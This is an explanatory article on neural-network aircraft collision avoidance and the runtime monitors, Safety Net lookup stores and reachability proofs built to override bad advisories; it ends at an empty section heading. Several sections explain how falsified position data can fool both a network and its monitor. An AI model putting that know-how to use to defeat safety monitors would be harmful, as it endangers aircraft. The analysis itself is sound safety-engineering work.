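# Runtime monitors and shields for neural aircraft collision avoidance

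## Neural collision avoidance and the systems that can override it

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, instructs the pilot or autopilot how to avoid it. It is the last of several layers of protection and matters when the others have failed. Airspace design and flight planning keep most traffic apart, for example by assigning odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even ones to westbound flights. Air traffic controllers, or pilots looking out of the window, resolve most of the remaining conflicts. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the collision avoidance system is mostly active in the final minute before an impending collision.

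Within that minute, the system has to estimate where both aircraft are, predict where they are going, and issue an advisory to climb, descend, turn, or take no action. The protected aircraft is called the ownship, and the other is called the intruder. Engineers count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when the two pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Aircraft can come that close without touching, and using this margin lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point.

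Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system. Since the mid-1990s this has been TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. Its successor, the ACAS X family, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer optimises in advance. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu is for uncrewed ones. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table, or to learn avoidance without one. These networks mostly give sensible advisories but occasionally give wrong ones, so researchers have also studied adding a second component that can overrule the network in flight. Whether that component helps depends a good deal on why the advisory was wrong.

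### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose outcomes are partly random. For vertical advisories, the state of the encounter has five variables: the altitude difference, the climb or descent rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left before the two lose horizontal separation. Horizontal advisories need seven variables, including range, bearing, relative heading and both speeds. A transition model assigns a probability to each possible next state, allowing for pilots who respond slowly and intruders that accelerate at random. A reward function sets a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The smaller penalties discourage needless alerts, which distract crews and reduce their trust in the system.

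The designers solve this problem on the ground, long before any flight. The computation starts at the moment of collision, where the outcome is certain, and works backwards through time, giving every advisory in every state a score. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the update as

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

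Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching state s′ next, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum over all advisories available there. An advisory's score is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted future reward the system can expect if it chooses the best advisory at every later step. The final scores form the table.

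In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the best one. Because the current state is never known exactly, ACAS X takes a weighted average of the scores across a set of possible states. This accounts for uncertainty about where the aircraft are now. The optimisation on the ground has already included uncertainty about what they will do next.

In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the resulting policy gives no advisory when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, because it is better to wait and see whether the intruder will end up above or below. It also gives none when a collision is seconds away and neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it. The absence of an advisory therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe, and anything that checks the system's output also has to check the cases where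 it gives no advisory.

### Why researchers turned to networks

Each added variable multiplies the number of states. VerticalCAS, an open-source research system that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa, has 65 altitude differences, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 time steps and nine previous advisories. That makes about 36 million states, each with nine scores, in a table of 1.22 GB. Real systems are bigger. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output of the optimisation needs hundreds of gigabytes, and that the horizontal ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers have thinned it by a factor of about 180. Avionics computers typically have hundreds of megabytes of memory; the paper's example, a recent GE flight management computer, has 512 MB.

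A neural network can approximate the table in far less space. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, that together occupied 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and returned the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the saving, because the table covered 39 vertical rates for the intruder, while the networks had no input for that rate, as the study went on to examine only intruders in level flight. Even so, a reduction of this order would make it feasible to store the logic on existing hardware.

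Neural networks are no longer the only way to shrink the lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) encodes five ACAS Xu tables of 944 MB each as diagrams that branch on yes-or-no tests and merge identical branches. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB and reproduces the table's advisory at every entry. However, the diagrams keep only the best-scoring advisory and discard the scores. ACAS X needs the scores when it faces several intruders at once, because it then picks the advisory whose worst score against any of them is highest. A network trained on the scores can still do this approximately. For a single intruder, saving memory is a much weaker reason to use a network than it was in 2019.

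Approved equipment still uses tables. The ACAS X standards specify the algorithm as computer code, and manufacturers show that their units conform to it. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) contrast this practice with the performance-based approach Europe plans for some drone systems. A European Union rule in force since 10 March 2025 lets larger aircraft carry ACAS Xa in place of the older equipment, FlightGlobal reported. In the United States, the FAA (2026) signed an order covering the ACAS Xu standard in February 2026, according to its March status list. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is at an earlier stage. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) opened a draft to comment in March, and in June the FAA (2026) still listed the standard without a document number. The neural versions remain research prototypes. Christensen and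 colleagues describe VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS, as proof-of-concept approximations, and estimate that the full state spaces of the standardised systems are up to four orders of magnitude larger.

Some researchers skip the table and use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error over many simulated encounters. The state no longer has to be divided into discrete steps, so the designer can include more variables. Katz and colleagues caution that such techniques are "often brittle" and need careful tuning. Engineers also have no table to compare the network against, where any mismatch would count as an error, so they can find its errors only through simulation, proof or experience.

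### Where a bad advisory comes from

The most obvious source of error is the network itself, which may misrepresent the table. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this error because most states require no action, and those are the easy ones. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks that researchers most often use as a stand-in for ACAS Xu. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where it called for no action, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it called for a manoeuvre. Not every mismatch is dangerous, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one also counts, but some can send the ownship towards the intruder. This kind of error is manageable because the table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can compare the network with every entry before flight.

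Such a comparison does not help when the other aircraft does something the designers did not foresee, or manoeuvres with hostile intent. The table is optimal only for the behaviour in its transition model. VerticalCAS assumes that the intruder accelerates vertically by no more than an eighth of gravity and gives the two extremes a probability of a quarter each, and HorizontalCAS assumes turns of no more than one degree per second. The optimisation did not consider an intruder that turns faster than that, and a perfect copy of the table will reproduce the table's mistake. This hazard predates neural networks. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory, and Katz and colleagues count TCAS's fixed assumptions about behaviour as a factor.

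Even when the network is accurate and the intruder predictable, the computer may receive a false position. ACAS X handles ordinary sensor noise by averaging over possible states, but this works only if the true state is among them with a reasonable weight. A falsified satellite position, or a false report broadcast by another aircraft, can shift the whole set away from the true state. Researchers call a reading altered in this way an adversarial input. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes random error, whose rate lets an engineer calculate a bound on risk, from deliberate error, which has no such rate. The study concerns radio networks, but its general point also applies here.

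### The override

Most proposals for catching these errors in flight derive from a design called Simplex. Engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical machinery, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The primary system, here the neural network, outputs an action, and a monitor checks whether it is safe. A switching rule then selects either that action or one from a fallback that is simpler and better understood than the network. The monitor and fallback together form a shield, and the general practice is called run-time assurance.

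The attraction of this approach is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety guarantee, where it holds, applies to any primary system, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. They have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback instead. These are usually smaller and easier to verify, although each application needs a new switching rule.

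The monitor must test whether the aircraft can still avoid a collision, not just whether it is safe at this instant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which recovery is still possible. A vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it can recover only while v²/2b is no greater than its distance d from the obstacle. The same idea applies to two manoeuvring aircraft, although the boundary of the recoverable states is much harder to calculate.

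Once the recoverable set is known, the switching rule is simple. The monitor predicts the state that would result if the aircraft followed the primary system for one more step. If that state is still recoverable, the monitor passes the primary system's output through; otherwise, the fallback takes over. When the set is too complicated to compute in advance, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and accept the primary system's output only if the simulated path stays clear and ends in a state known to be safe. A variant called a safety filter changes the command as little as possible instead of replacing it. The designer must also decide when to return control to the primary system, either as soon as the danger has passed or only after a further condition is met, such as a clear flight path.

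### What has to be true for it to work

A shield contains an error only under four conditions, and each of them can fail separately.

The monitor's estimate must be accurate enough to show which side of the safety boundary the state is on, but, as Al-Eryani observes, the monitor does not need to know the whole state. An error of 200 feet in the intruder's position is harmless at ten miles, but at half a mile it may put the estimate on the wrong side of the boundary.

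Its model of motion must also be accurate. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. A designer can make the model more tolerant by replacing the single predicted path with a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could enter under stated limits on its motion. Those limits are still assumptions. Widening them protects against a more erratic intruder but causes more interventions in encounters that would have ended harmlessly.

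A monitor must also time its override well. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the speeds HorizontalCAS assumes, 200 and 185 feet per second, close 385 feet every second. TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to respond, and in that time the gap shrinks by 1,925 feet, nearly four times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. A monitor that waits for the last recoverable moment without allowing for the pilot's response time will therefore act too late. One that intervenes much earlier will often override a network that was about to act correctly, and too many false alarms make crews lose confidence in the system.

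Finally, the fallback must be safe from the moment it takes over. A hovering drone or a ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving. It can fly a holding circle, although this is unsafe if the intruder's path crosses the circle. Where the fallback is the original table, the shield inherits the table's faults. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the ACAS Xu networks, such as how the system should respond to an intruder from a given direction, and found that four fail somewhere in the tables. Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks and not as proofs of safety, so the failures show that agreeing with the table does not guarantee good behaviour, but not that the tables are dangerous.

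A shield is strongest against errors that do not affect its monitor's data or model of motion. The Simplex design is therefore best suited to cases where the network misrepresents its table. An unforeseen manoeuvre undermines the model of motion. False data distort the monitor's estimate of the situation, in which case the design may offer no protection.

### When the monitor reads the same false position

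Suppose that the ownship and an intruder are both in level flight and will cross paths in twelve seconds. The intruder is 300 feet above the ownship, so if neither maneuvers, they will pass close to each other but without an NMAC. False data, however, place the intruder 300 feet below. The network advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, which would be a good advisory if the data were correct. The monitor uses the same false position, calculates that the climb will increase the separation to 600 feet, and approves it. Climbing at 25 feet per second, the ownship gains 300 feet in those twelve seconds (ignoring the delay before the climb starts) and reaches exactly the intruder's altitude.

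Every component worked as designed. An override would not have helped, because a fallback that uses the same position data would also command a climb. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single fault defeats both the primary system and its safeguard.

The standard remedy is diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a computation leaves a system open to faults that strike every copy, and that using different algorithms or different sensors reduces shared failure modes. In collision avoidance, these two kinds of diversity catch different errors. A monitor with a different algorithm can catch a network that has misrepresented its table, but it will still approve the climb in the example if its position data come from the same source as the network's. Only an independent measurement of the intruder's altitude would expose that error. Encrypting or authenticating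 the data would not, because, as Al-Eryani stresses, authentication establishes where a message came from, not whether its content is true.

Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors that look for missing signals, stale readings and values outside a reasonable range, and that stop a shield from acting on them. One of their examples is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. If its navigation unit fails, the system must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These checks catch broken sensors, but a false altitude reading of 300 feet below would pass because it is current, complete and within a reasonable range. Catching it needs a second source. Conventional collision avoidance systems already require one for some data: they may use an aircraft's broadcast position (ADS-B) only if it agrees with a direct interrogation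 of its transponder.

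## Lookup tables that replace a network's known errors

Engineers can compare a network with every entry of the table it copies and record each disagreement before flight. A Safety Net is this record, carried on board with the network. In flight, the system first searches the record for the current state and issues the table's advisory if it finds an entry. Otherwise, it issues the network's advisory, which is known to match the table's in that state.

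This is an unusual shield because its monitor only checks whether the state is on a list. It doesn't predict where the aircraft are going or judge whether an advisory is dangerous. The fallback is a fragment of the original table, and it replaces the wrong advisory within the same update, so the override cannot come too late relative to the table. As Christensen and colleagues point out, a worse network only makes the list longer, so the combined system uses more memory but still agrees with the table.

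### The first version checked boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed the design for ACAS Xu's horizontal advisories in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the possible encounters into boxes. Each box contains all the states between neighbouring grid values for range, bearing and relative heading, and has a table entry at each of its eight corners. The network passed a box if every advisory it could give inside the box also appeared at one of the corners.

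The team checked this with formal verification tools, because sampling can't cover the infinitely many states in a box. The first tool, DeepPoly, calculates outer bounds on the network's possible outputs. A pass is a proof, but a failure may only mean that the bounds were too loose. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. Any box that still lacked a proof went into the store.

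Even this was feasible only for part of the problem. The team fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they judged to be the worst case most of the time, and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation. Fixing the speeds alone cut the number of boxes from about 37 million to 304,000. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best designs matched the table about 95% of the time, and their stores took up 162 kB and 39 kB, alongside networks of 122 MB and 218 MB.

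The stores could be so small partly because the test was lenient where advisories change. If the advisory was a strong left turn at one corner of a box and a strong right at another, the network could give either of them anywhere in the box and still pass. About 13% of the boxes had more than one advisory among their corners, and these lie along the boundaries where the system has to choose between manoeuvres.

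### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues (2026) check points instead of boxes. At each point they compare the network's advisory with the table's, which requires no solver. They use the research systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and their code is public. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories, and each network covers 32 ranges, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

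The whole table serves as both training and test data, because the network will never receive an input from outside it. Networks are normally tested on data they were not trained on, and memorising the training data is considered a fault, but here it is the aim. The team compared three activation functions (the simple non-linear step inside each node), networks of two to seven layers, and layers of 25 to 200 nodes, training each combination five times. They chose three layers of 100 nodes for HorizontalCAS and five for VerticalCAS, and kept the best of the five runs for each network. Training took 77 and 269 hours on one workstation.

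| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points where the network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean time per advisory, desktop processor | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

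These shares imply about 7,500 stored entries for HorizontalCAS and about 810,000 for VerticalCAS, where the store makes up 99.4% of the total. The VerticalCAS average is surprising because, in the comparison of designs, the typical VerticalCAS network left far fewer errors than the typical HorizontalCAS one. A few hard cases among the nine previous advisories would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, giving the networks for those advisories their own design should shrink the store, and according to the study, the largest gains should come from tailoring the VerticalCAS networks individually.

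Evaluation is fast enough for ACAS X, which updates its advisory about once a second. A working system has to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts this at hundreds of network evaluations per update. At 46 microseconds each, 500 evaluations would take 23 milliseconds. Aircraft computers are slower than desktops, but even on a BeagleBone Green, a small embedded board, Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 514 microseconds for the older ACAS Xu networks. At that rate, 500 evaluations would take about a quarter of a second.

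### How much memory it saves

Christensen and colleagues report that, compared with a full ACAS X table of 4 GiB or more, the Safety Net is almost three orders of magnitude smaller for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one order of magnitude smaller for VerticalCAS. But the research tables for these two systems are much smaller than a full ACAS X table. At four bytes per score, the whole HorizontalCAS table would take about 43 MB, so the reduction relative to that table is roughly ninefold. For VerticalCAS, the corresponding reduction is between five- and sixfold.

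Even this comparison favors the Safety Net, because the final networks learn only which advisory is best and discard the scores. A table of best advisories would need one byte per state and no coordinates, since an entry's position identifies its state. It would take 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 34.8 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Net in both cases. The published store uses about 280 bytes per VerticalCAS entry where 17 would be enough, and the team estimates that a compact version would reduce the VerticalCAS total to 20 MiB. But nine advisories fit in half a byte, which would reduce the VerticalCAS table to about 17 MiB. The table would give the same answer at every grid point without a network.

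A network is more useful when the table it replaces is larger, and the full ACAS X problem is much larger than the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS problems. The version of HorizontalCAS used here fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. HorizontalCAS covers ranges up to 56,000 feet, while the standard covers about 85,000 feet for head-on traffic. VerticalCAS covers climbs and descents up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard. Neither system represents the full coordination between two equipped aircraft, and HorizontalCAS cannot combine a turn with a climb or descent.

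Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. If the networks still missed 0.35% of them, each would need 4.2 million stored entries. At 13 bytes per entry, the compact size they give for HorizontalCAS, 40 such stores would fill about 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of their example flight computer. The real ACAS Xu table is coarser. Julian and colleagues count 120 million points after thinning, and the same error rate there would leave 420,000 entries, which would fit easily. The error rate is a guess, though, and how poorly the older networks did in states that call for a manoeuvre suggests it could be much higher. Christensen and colleagues present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for certified equipment.

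For a single intruder, the decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues are a strong alternative. They take up less than 3 MB per table, compared with 65 MB or more for a network with its Safety Net, according to the same paper.

### What is lost with the scores

Discarding the scores makes no difference when the system knows the state exactly and faces one intruder. ACAS X, however, averages scores over several possible states. Suppose two states are equally likely. In the first, a climb scores 0 and a descent scores −1. In the second, a climb scores −100 and a descent scores −2. A system that stores only the best advisory for each state has a climb for the first and a descent for the second, and cannot choose between them. Averaging the scores gives −50 for the climb and −1.5 for the descent, so the descent is clearly better.

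Training the networks on the full scores would keep this information, but in the VerticalCAS comparison, networks trained that way typically left at least ten times as many points to store, particularly when the networks were small. Julian and colleagues had earlier found that a network trained simply to minimise the error in the scores reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small numerical error can swap them. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the order of the advisories raised this to between 90% and 94%.

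A Safety Net built on such networks would still guarantee only that the top advisory is correct at each point, not that the scores are. An average of the scores over several states could therefore be wrong even if the top advisory was right in each state.

### Between the grid points

Aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point, so the system of Christensen and colleagues rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point before it searches the store. The network also receives the rounded state, so no untested input can reach it. But the comparison before flight doesn't show that the advisory for the grid point suits the actual encounter. The team limits its guarantee to the grid and leaves the states in between to future work.

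The rounding can be large. VerticalCAS has altitude steps of 25 feet when the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, but 250 feet when they are between 1,000 and 3,000 feet apart. HorizontalCAS has bearing steps of nine degrees. An intruder 10,000 feet away and four degrees to the right of the nose is about 700 feet to the right of the ownship's line of flight, but the system treats it as straight ahead. If the intruder is flying the opposite way on a parallel track, a left turn would widen the gap. For an intruder straight ahead, left and right are about equally good, so the system may advise a right turn. The next updates may correct this in time, but only a closed-loop proof, which follows both aircraft from one update to the next, could establish that they will.

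The version of the Safety Net that checks boxes covers every state between the points, but it accepts any advisory found at a corner of the box. The other version requires the exact advisory at each point and leaves the states between points unchecked.

Sources disagree about whether the Safety Net's rounding is a step backwards from the original tables. Christensen and colleagues write that the tables interpolate between grid points. Julian and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point, and *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, does too. If ACAS Xu does use the nearest point, the Safety Net rounds no more than the table it replaces.

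Some evidence suggests that rounding to the nearest grid point reduces safety. Julian and colleagues ran 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, in which a large network that disagreed with the table in 2% of states had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.27 against 1.55 per 10,000 encounters). They attribute this to the network's scores changing gradually, while the table's jump from one grid point to the next. But when they replaced the large network with 45 small ones to save computing time, and tested these against a revised table in ten million encounters, the first set did worse than the table (1.85 against 1.47). The rate fell to 1.45 only after two changes to the training.

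A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a dangerous error, and a Safety Net that rounds its inputs gives up any benefit from a smoother response. In exchange, engineers know in advance every advisory the system can give and can trace each one to the table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this would also meet several of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's verification objectives.

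### Reordering the scores

A network's output can also be corrected without storing any part of the table. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a final layer that enforces written rules. Each rule constrains the order of the output scores when the input meets a given condition. Under one rule for ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" (the advisory to take no action) must not have the highest score if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship.

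The layer first finds the rules whose conditions the current input meets. If the scores already satisfy those rules, it changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for an order that satisfies them all, preferring orders that keep the network's first choice on top, and rearranges the existing scores to fit. If the rules contradict one another, the layer gives no advisory.

The paper works through a second rule, under which "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. If the network's scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the first is for "clear of conflict", the rule is broken. The layer rearranges the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. "Clear of conflict" is now third, and the advisory with 900 still ranks first. But the change could affect what the aircraft does, because the order of the lower scores matters when the system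 averages over several possible states.

Both rules belong to the ten properties that Boniol and colleagues checked against the tables. Of the 45 standard ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one property that applied to them. Nine of the ten properties concern the order of the scores, and all 36 networks satisfied these with the extra layer. The tenth limits a score's value, which reordering cannot enforce. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per evaluation on a desktop with a graphics card. Leino and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on 5,000 test points per network, but the answers counted as correct came from the original networks, so this accuracy measures how often the layer preserved the networks' choices, not how well those choices matched the table.

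The rules specify much less than a table does. The rule about an intruder straight ahead forbids "clear of conflict" but doesn't set a direction to turn, so the layer selects another of the network's choices, which may be wrong. In some states the rules contradict the table. Boniol and colleagues found four rules that fail somewhere in the ACAS Xu tables, and at least three of them must be among the nine that the layer enforces. Where the table breaks an enforced rule, a Safety Net would return an answer that the layer is designed to prevent. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the rules should count as the true specification. Until regulators or designers decide, the two methods use different definitions of "correct".

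### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe the Safety Net's outputs as 100% correct. This means the advisory matches the table's for the state the system receives, rounded to the grid.

This protects against some attacks. An attacker with a copy of an unprotected network could search for states in which it gives a bad advisory, then falsify sensor readings to put the system in one of them. A Safety Net already stores every such state on the grid. Rounding also removes slight changes meant to exploit the network's behaviour between grid points. The attacker has to move the reading to a different grid point, and the system then returns the table's advisory for that point.

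But the advisory is correct only for the state the Safety Net receives, which may be false. In the earlier example, false data placed an intruder 300 feet below the ownship when it was 300 feet above. Both values are on the VerticalCAS altitude grid, so neither needs rounding, and the comparison before flight covered the false state as thoroughly as the true one. If the table's advisory for an intruder below is to climb, the Safety Net will return that advisory even though the intruder is above. This is inferred from the design, since the team ran no attack tests.

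The problem is practical because their operating concept assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B, so the intruder's position comes from the intruder's own transmissions. A range check would reject only states outside the grid, such as an altitude difference of more than 8,000 feet. The remaining safeguard is the pilot, who must decide whether the advisory is safe before following it.

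The self-correcting layer has the same weakness, because it tests its conditions on the same input. The rule about an intruder straight ahead applies only at ranges between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. If false data place an intruder at 2,000 feet when it is really at 1,700, the rule does not apply and will not stop the network from advising "clear of conflict".

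## Reachability checks and a rule against repeated reversals

A network can match its table at every grid point and still lead the ownship into a collision. The system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes where the ownship will be when the next one is due, so a series of individually reasonable advisories can end in a collision. Only a closed-loop proof can rule this out. Julian and Kochenderfer attempted such proofs on the ground for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. One proof failed until they added a rule that overrides the network in flight.

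### Finding every advisory a network could give

Like the first version of the Safety Net, Julian and Kochenderfer's method divides the states into small cells. For VerticalCAS they use 380 bands of altitude difference, 43 bands of ownship vertical rate and 40 one-second steps until the loss of horizontal separation, which makes 653,600 cells. The cells are thinnest where the aircraft are close in altitude. For each cell they need a list of every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.

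An analysis of the network's arithmetic can produce this list. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is fixed which nodes output zero, the network reduces to linear equations. A VerticalCAS network has 125 such nodes, so there are too many combinations to check one by one. The 2017 tool Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, to these networks. It searches for an input inside the cell that would give a particular advisory the best score, and considers a node's two cases separately only when it has to. If no such input exists, the network cannot give that advisory in that cell.

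Julian and Kochenderfer used Reluval, which calculates bounds on the scores instead. Suppose two nodes both output x, where x lies between 0 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the two ranges allows anything from −2 to 2. Reluval carries formulas through the network as well as ranges, so terms like these cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the cell and calculates bounds for each part.

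VerticalCAS required 52.5 million of these checks, which took 5.5 processor-hours. HorizontalCAS, with 74.1 million cells, required 14.8 billion checks and 227 hours. That is about 55 microseconds per check, so the total time is long because of the number of cells, not the difficulty of each check. Tools for difficult single questions have since become very fast. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program settled typical ACAS Xu questions in about two seconds each. However, each of those questions concerns only a single advisory, not what the aircraft does afterwards.

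### One second at a time

The VerticalCAS analysis starts with every cell 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For each cell and each advisory possible there, it calculates where the aircraft could be one second later. The next reachable set contains every cell that overlaps any of these results. The process repeats until the set includes an NMAC or stops changing.

Let h be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, v the ownship's vertical rate and a its vertical acceleration. If the intruder flies level, the bounds on the next altitude difference h′ are

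h′ ≥ h_min − v_max − ½ · a_max

h′ ≤ h_max − v_min − ½ · a_min

Time does not appear in the equations because each step lasts one second. In one example cell, the intruder is 400 to 416 feet above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. The network advises a descent, and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², so a is −12.2. After one step, the smallest possible altitude difference is 400 − 2 + 6.1, or 404.1 feet, and the largest is 416 − 0 + 6.1, or 422.1 feet. The ownship is then descending at 10.2 to 12.2 feet per second.

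If the next band of cells runs from 416 to 432 feet, the result overlaps both bands, and the whole of each is added to the set. This widens the range from 18 feet to 32. Julian and Kochenderfer limit this growth with a further bound on 2h′ + v′, where v′ is the new vertical rate. The acceleration cancels out of that sum, so the bound removes pairs of altitude difference and vertical rate that cannot occur together. In the example, an altitude difference of 404.1 feet is possible only if the ownship was climbing at 2 feet per second. It must then be descending at 10.2 feet per second, so the bound excludes a descent at 12.2.

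The analysis covers every state that the real aircraft could reach, and may also include some that they could not. If no NMAC appears among these states, the real system cannot have one within the assumed limits on motion. An NMAC that does appear may be real or may result from the outward rounding.

The calculation also has to continue after the countdown reaches zero, because the intruder could keep flying alongside the ownship at the same speed. For VerticalCAS, the reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later. Every further step would give the same set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

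### What the proofs cover

Julian and Kochenderfer widened the assumed range of accelerations until the VerticalCAS proof failed. When the aircraft responded to each manoeuvre advisory with exact accelerations, they were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. With a tolerance of 5 ft/s² either way, this minimum fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the NMAC limit. With a tolerance of 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

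A tolerance of 5 ft/s² is generous for a pilot who follows an advisory. It allows an ordinary descent to begin with an acceleration of 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², while the model behind the table allows 8.3 to 16.2. When the system advises no action, the proof allows the ownship only 8 ft/s² in either direction, compared with 10.7 in the model. The intruder flies level throughout.

For HorizontalCAS the assumptions are stricter. Both aircraft keep constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof then guarantees a separation of at least 1,046 feet at each one-second check. The aircraft close by at most 385 feet between checks, so they cannot come within 850 feet of each other. Even a slight tolerance in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable. The team then reduced the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The new networks tolerated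 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often because they issued turns in more situations.

The proof also failed when the intruder was as fast as the ownship. In these first trials, it failed because rounding outwards let the intruder creep closer than a real aircraft could. But Julian and Kochenderfer point to a more basic limit. An intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC, whatever advisory the ownship follows.

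### Holding the earlier advisory

The first VerticalCAS proofs assume that the pilot responds immediately. Julian and Kochenderfer then modeled a three-second delay by letting the pilot follow any of the last three advisories at each step. With this delay, many NMACs became reachable, even with exact accelerations.

Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs through the intruder's altitude. The intruder is now below, so the network reverses its advice to a climb at about the time the pilot begins the descent. The ownship crosses the intruder's altitude again, and the network reverses again. The aircraft can stay close in altitude until they lose horizontal separation. Each advisory suits the aircraft's positions when it is issued, so a monitor that checks advisories one by one could approve them all.

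The remedy is a rule that lets the network reverse its advice only once. If the network outputs a second reversal, the system keeps the earlier advisory. With this rule in the model, the reachable set no longer contained an NMAC, and the proof succeeded for a delay of three seconds.

This is a small shield, with the counter as its monitor and the earlier advisory as its fallback. Unusually, the monitor uses only the system's own past advisories and no position data, so false data cannot make a forbidden reversal look acceptable. But if a false reading causes the first reversal, the rule would block a return to the correct advisory, because that would be the second reversal. If the intruder manoeuvres, a second reversal might be necessary, and the rule would block that too. The proof covers neither case, since it assumes accurate data and a level intruder.

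### A failed proof with 5% position error

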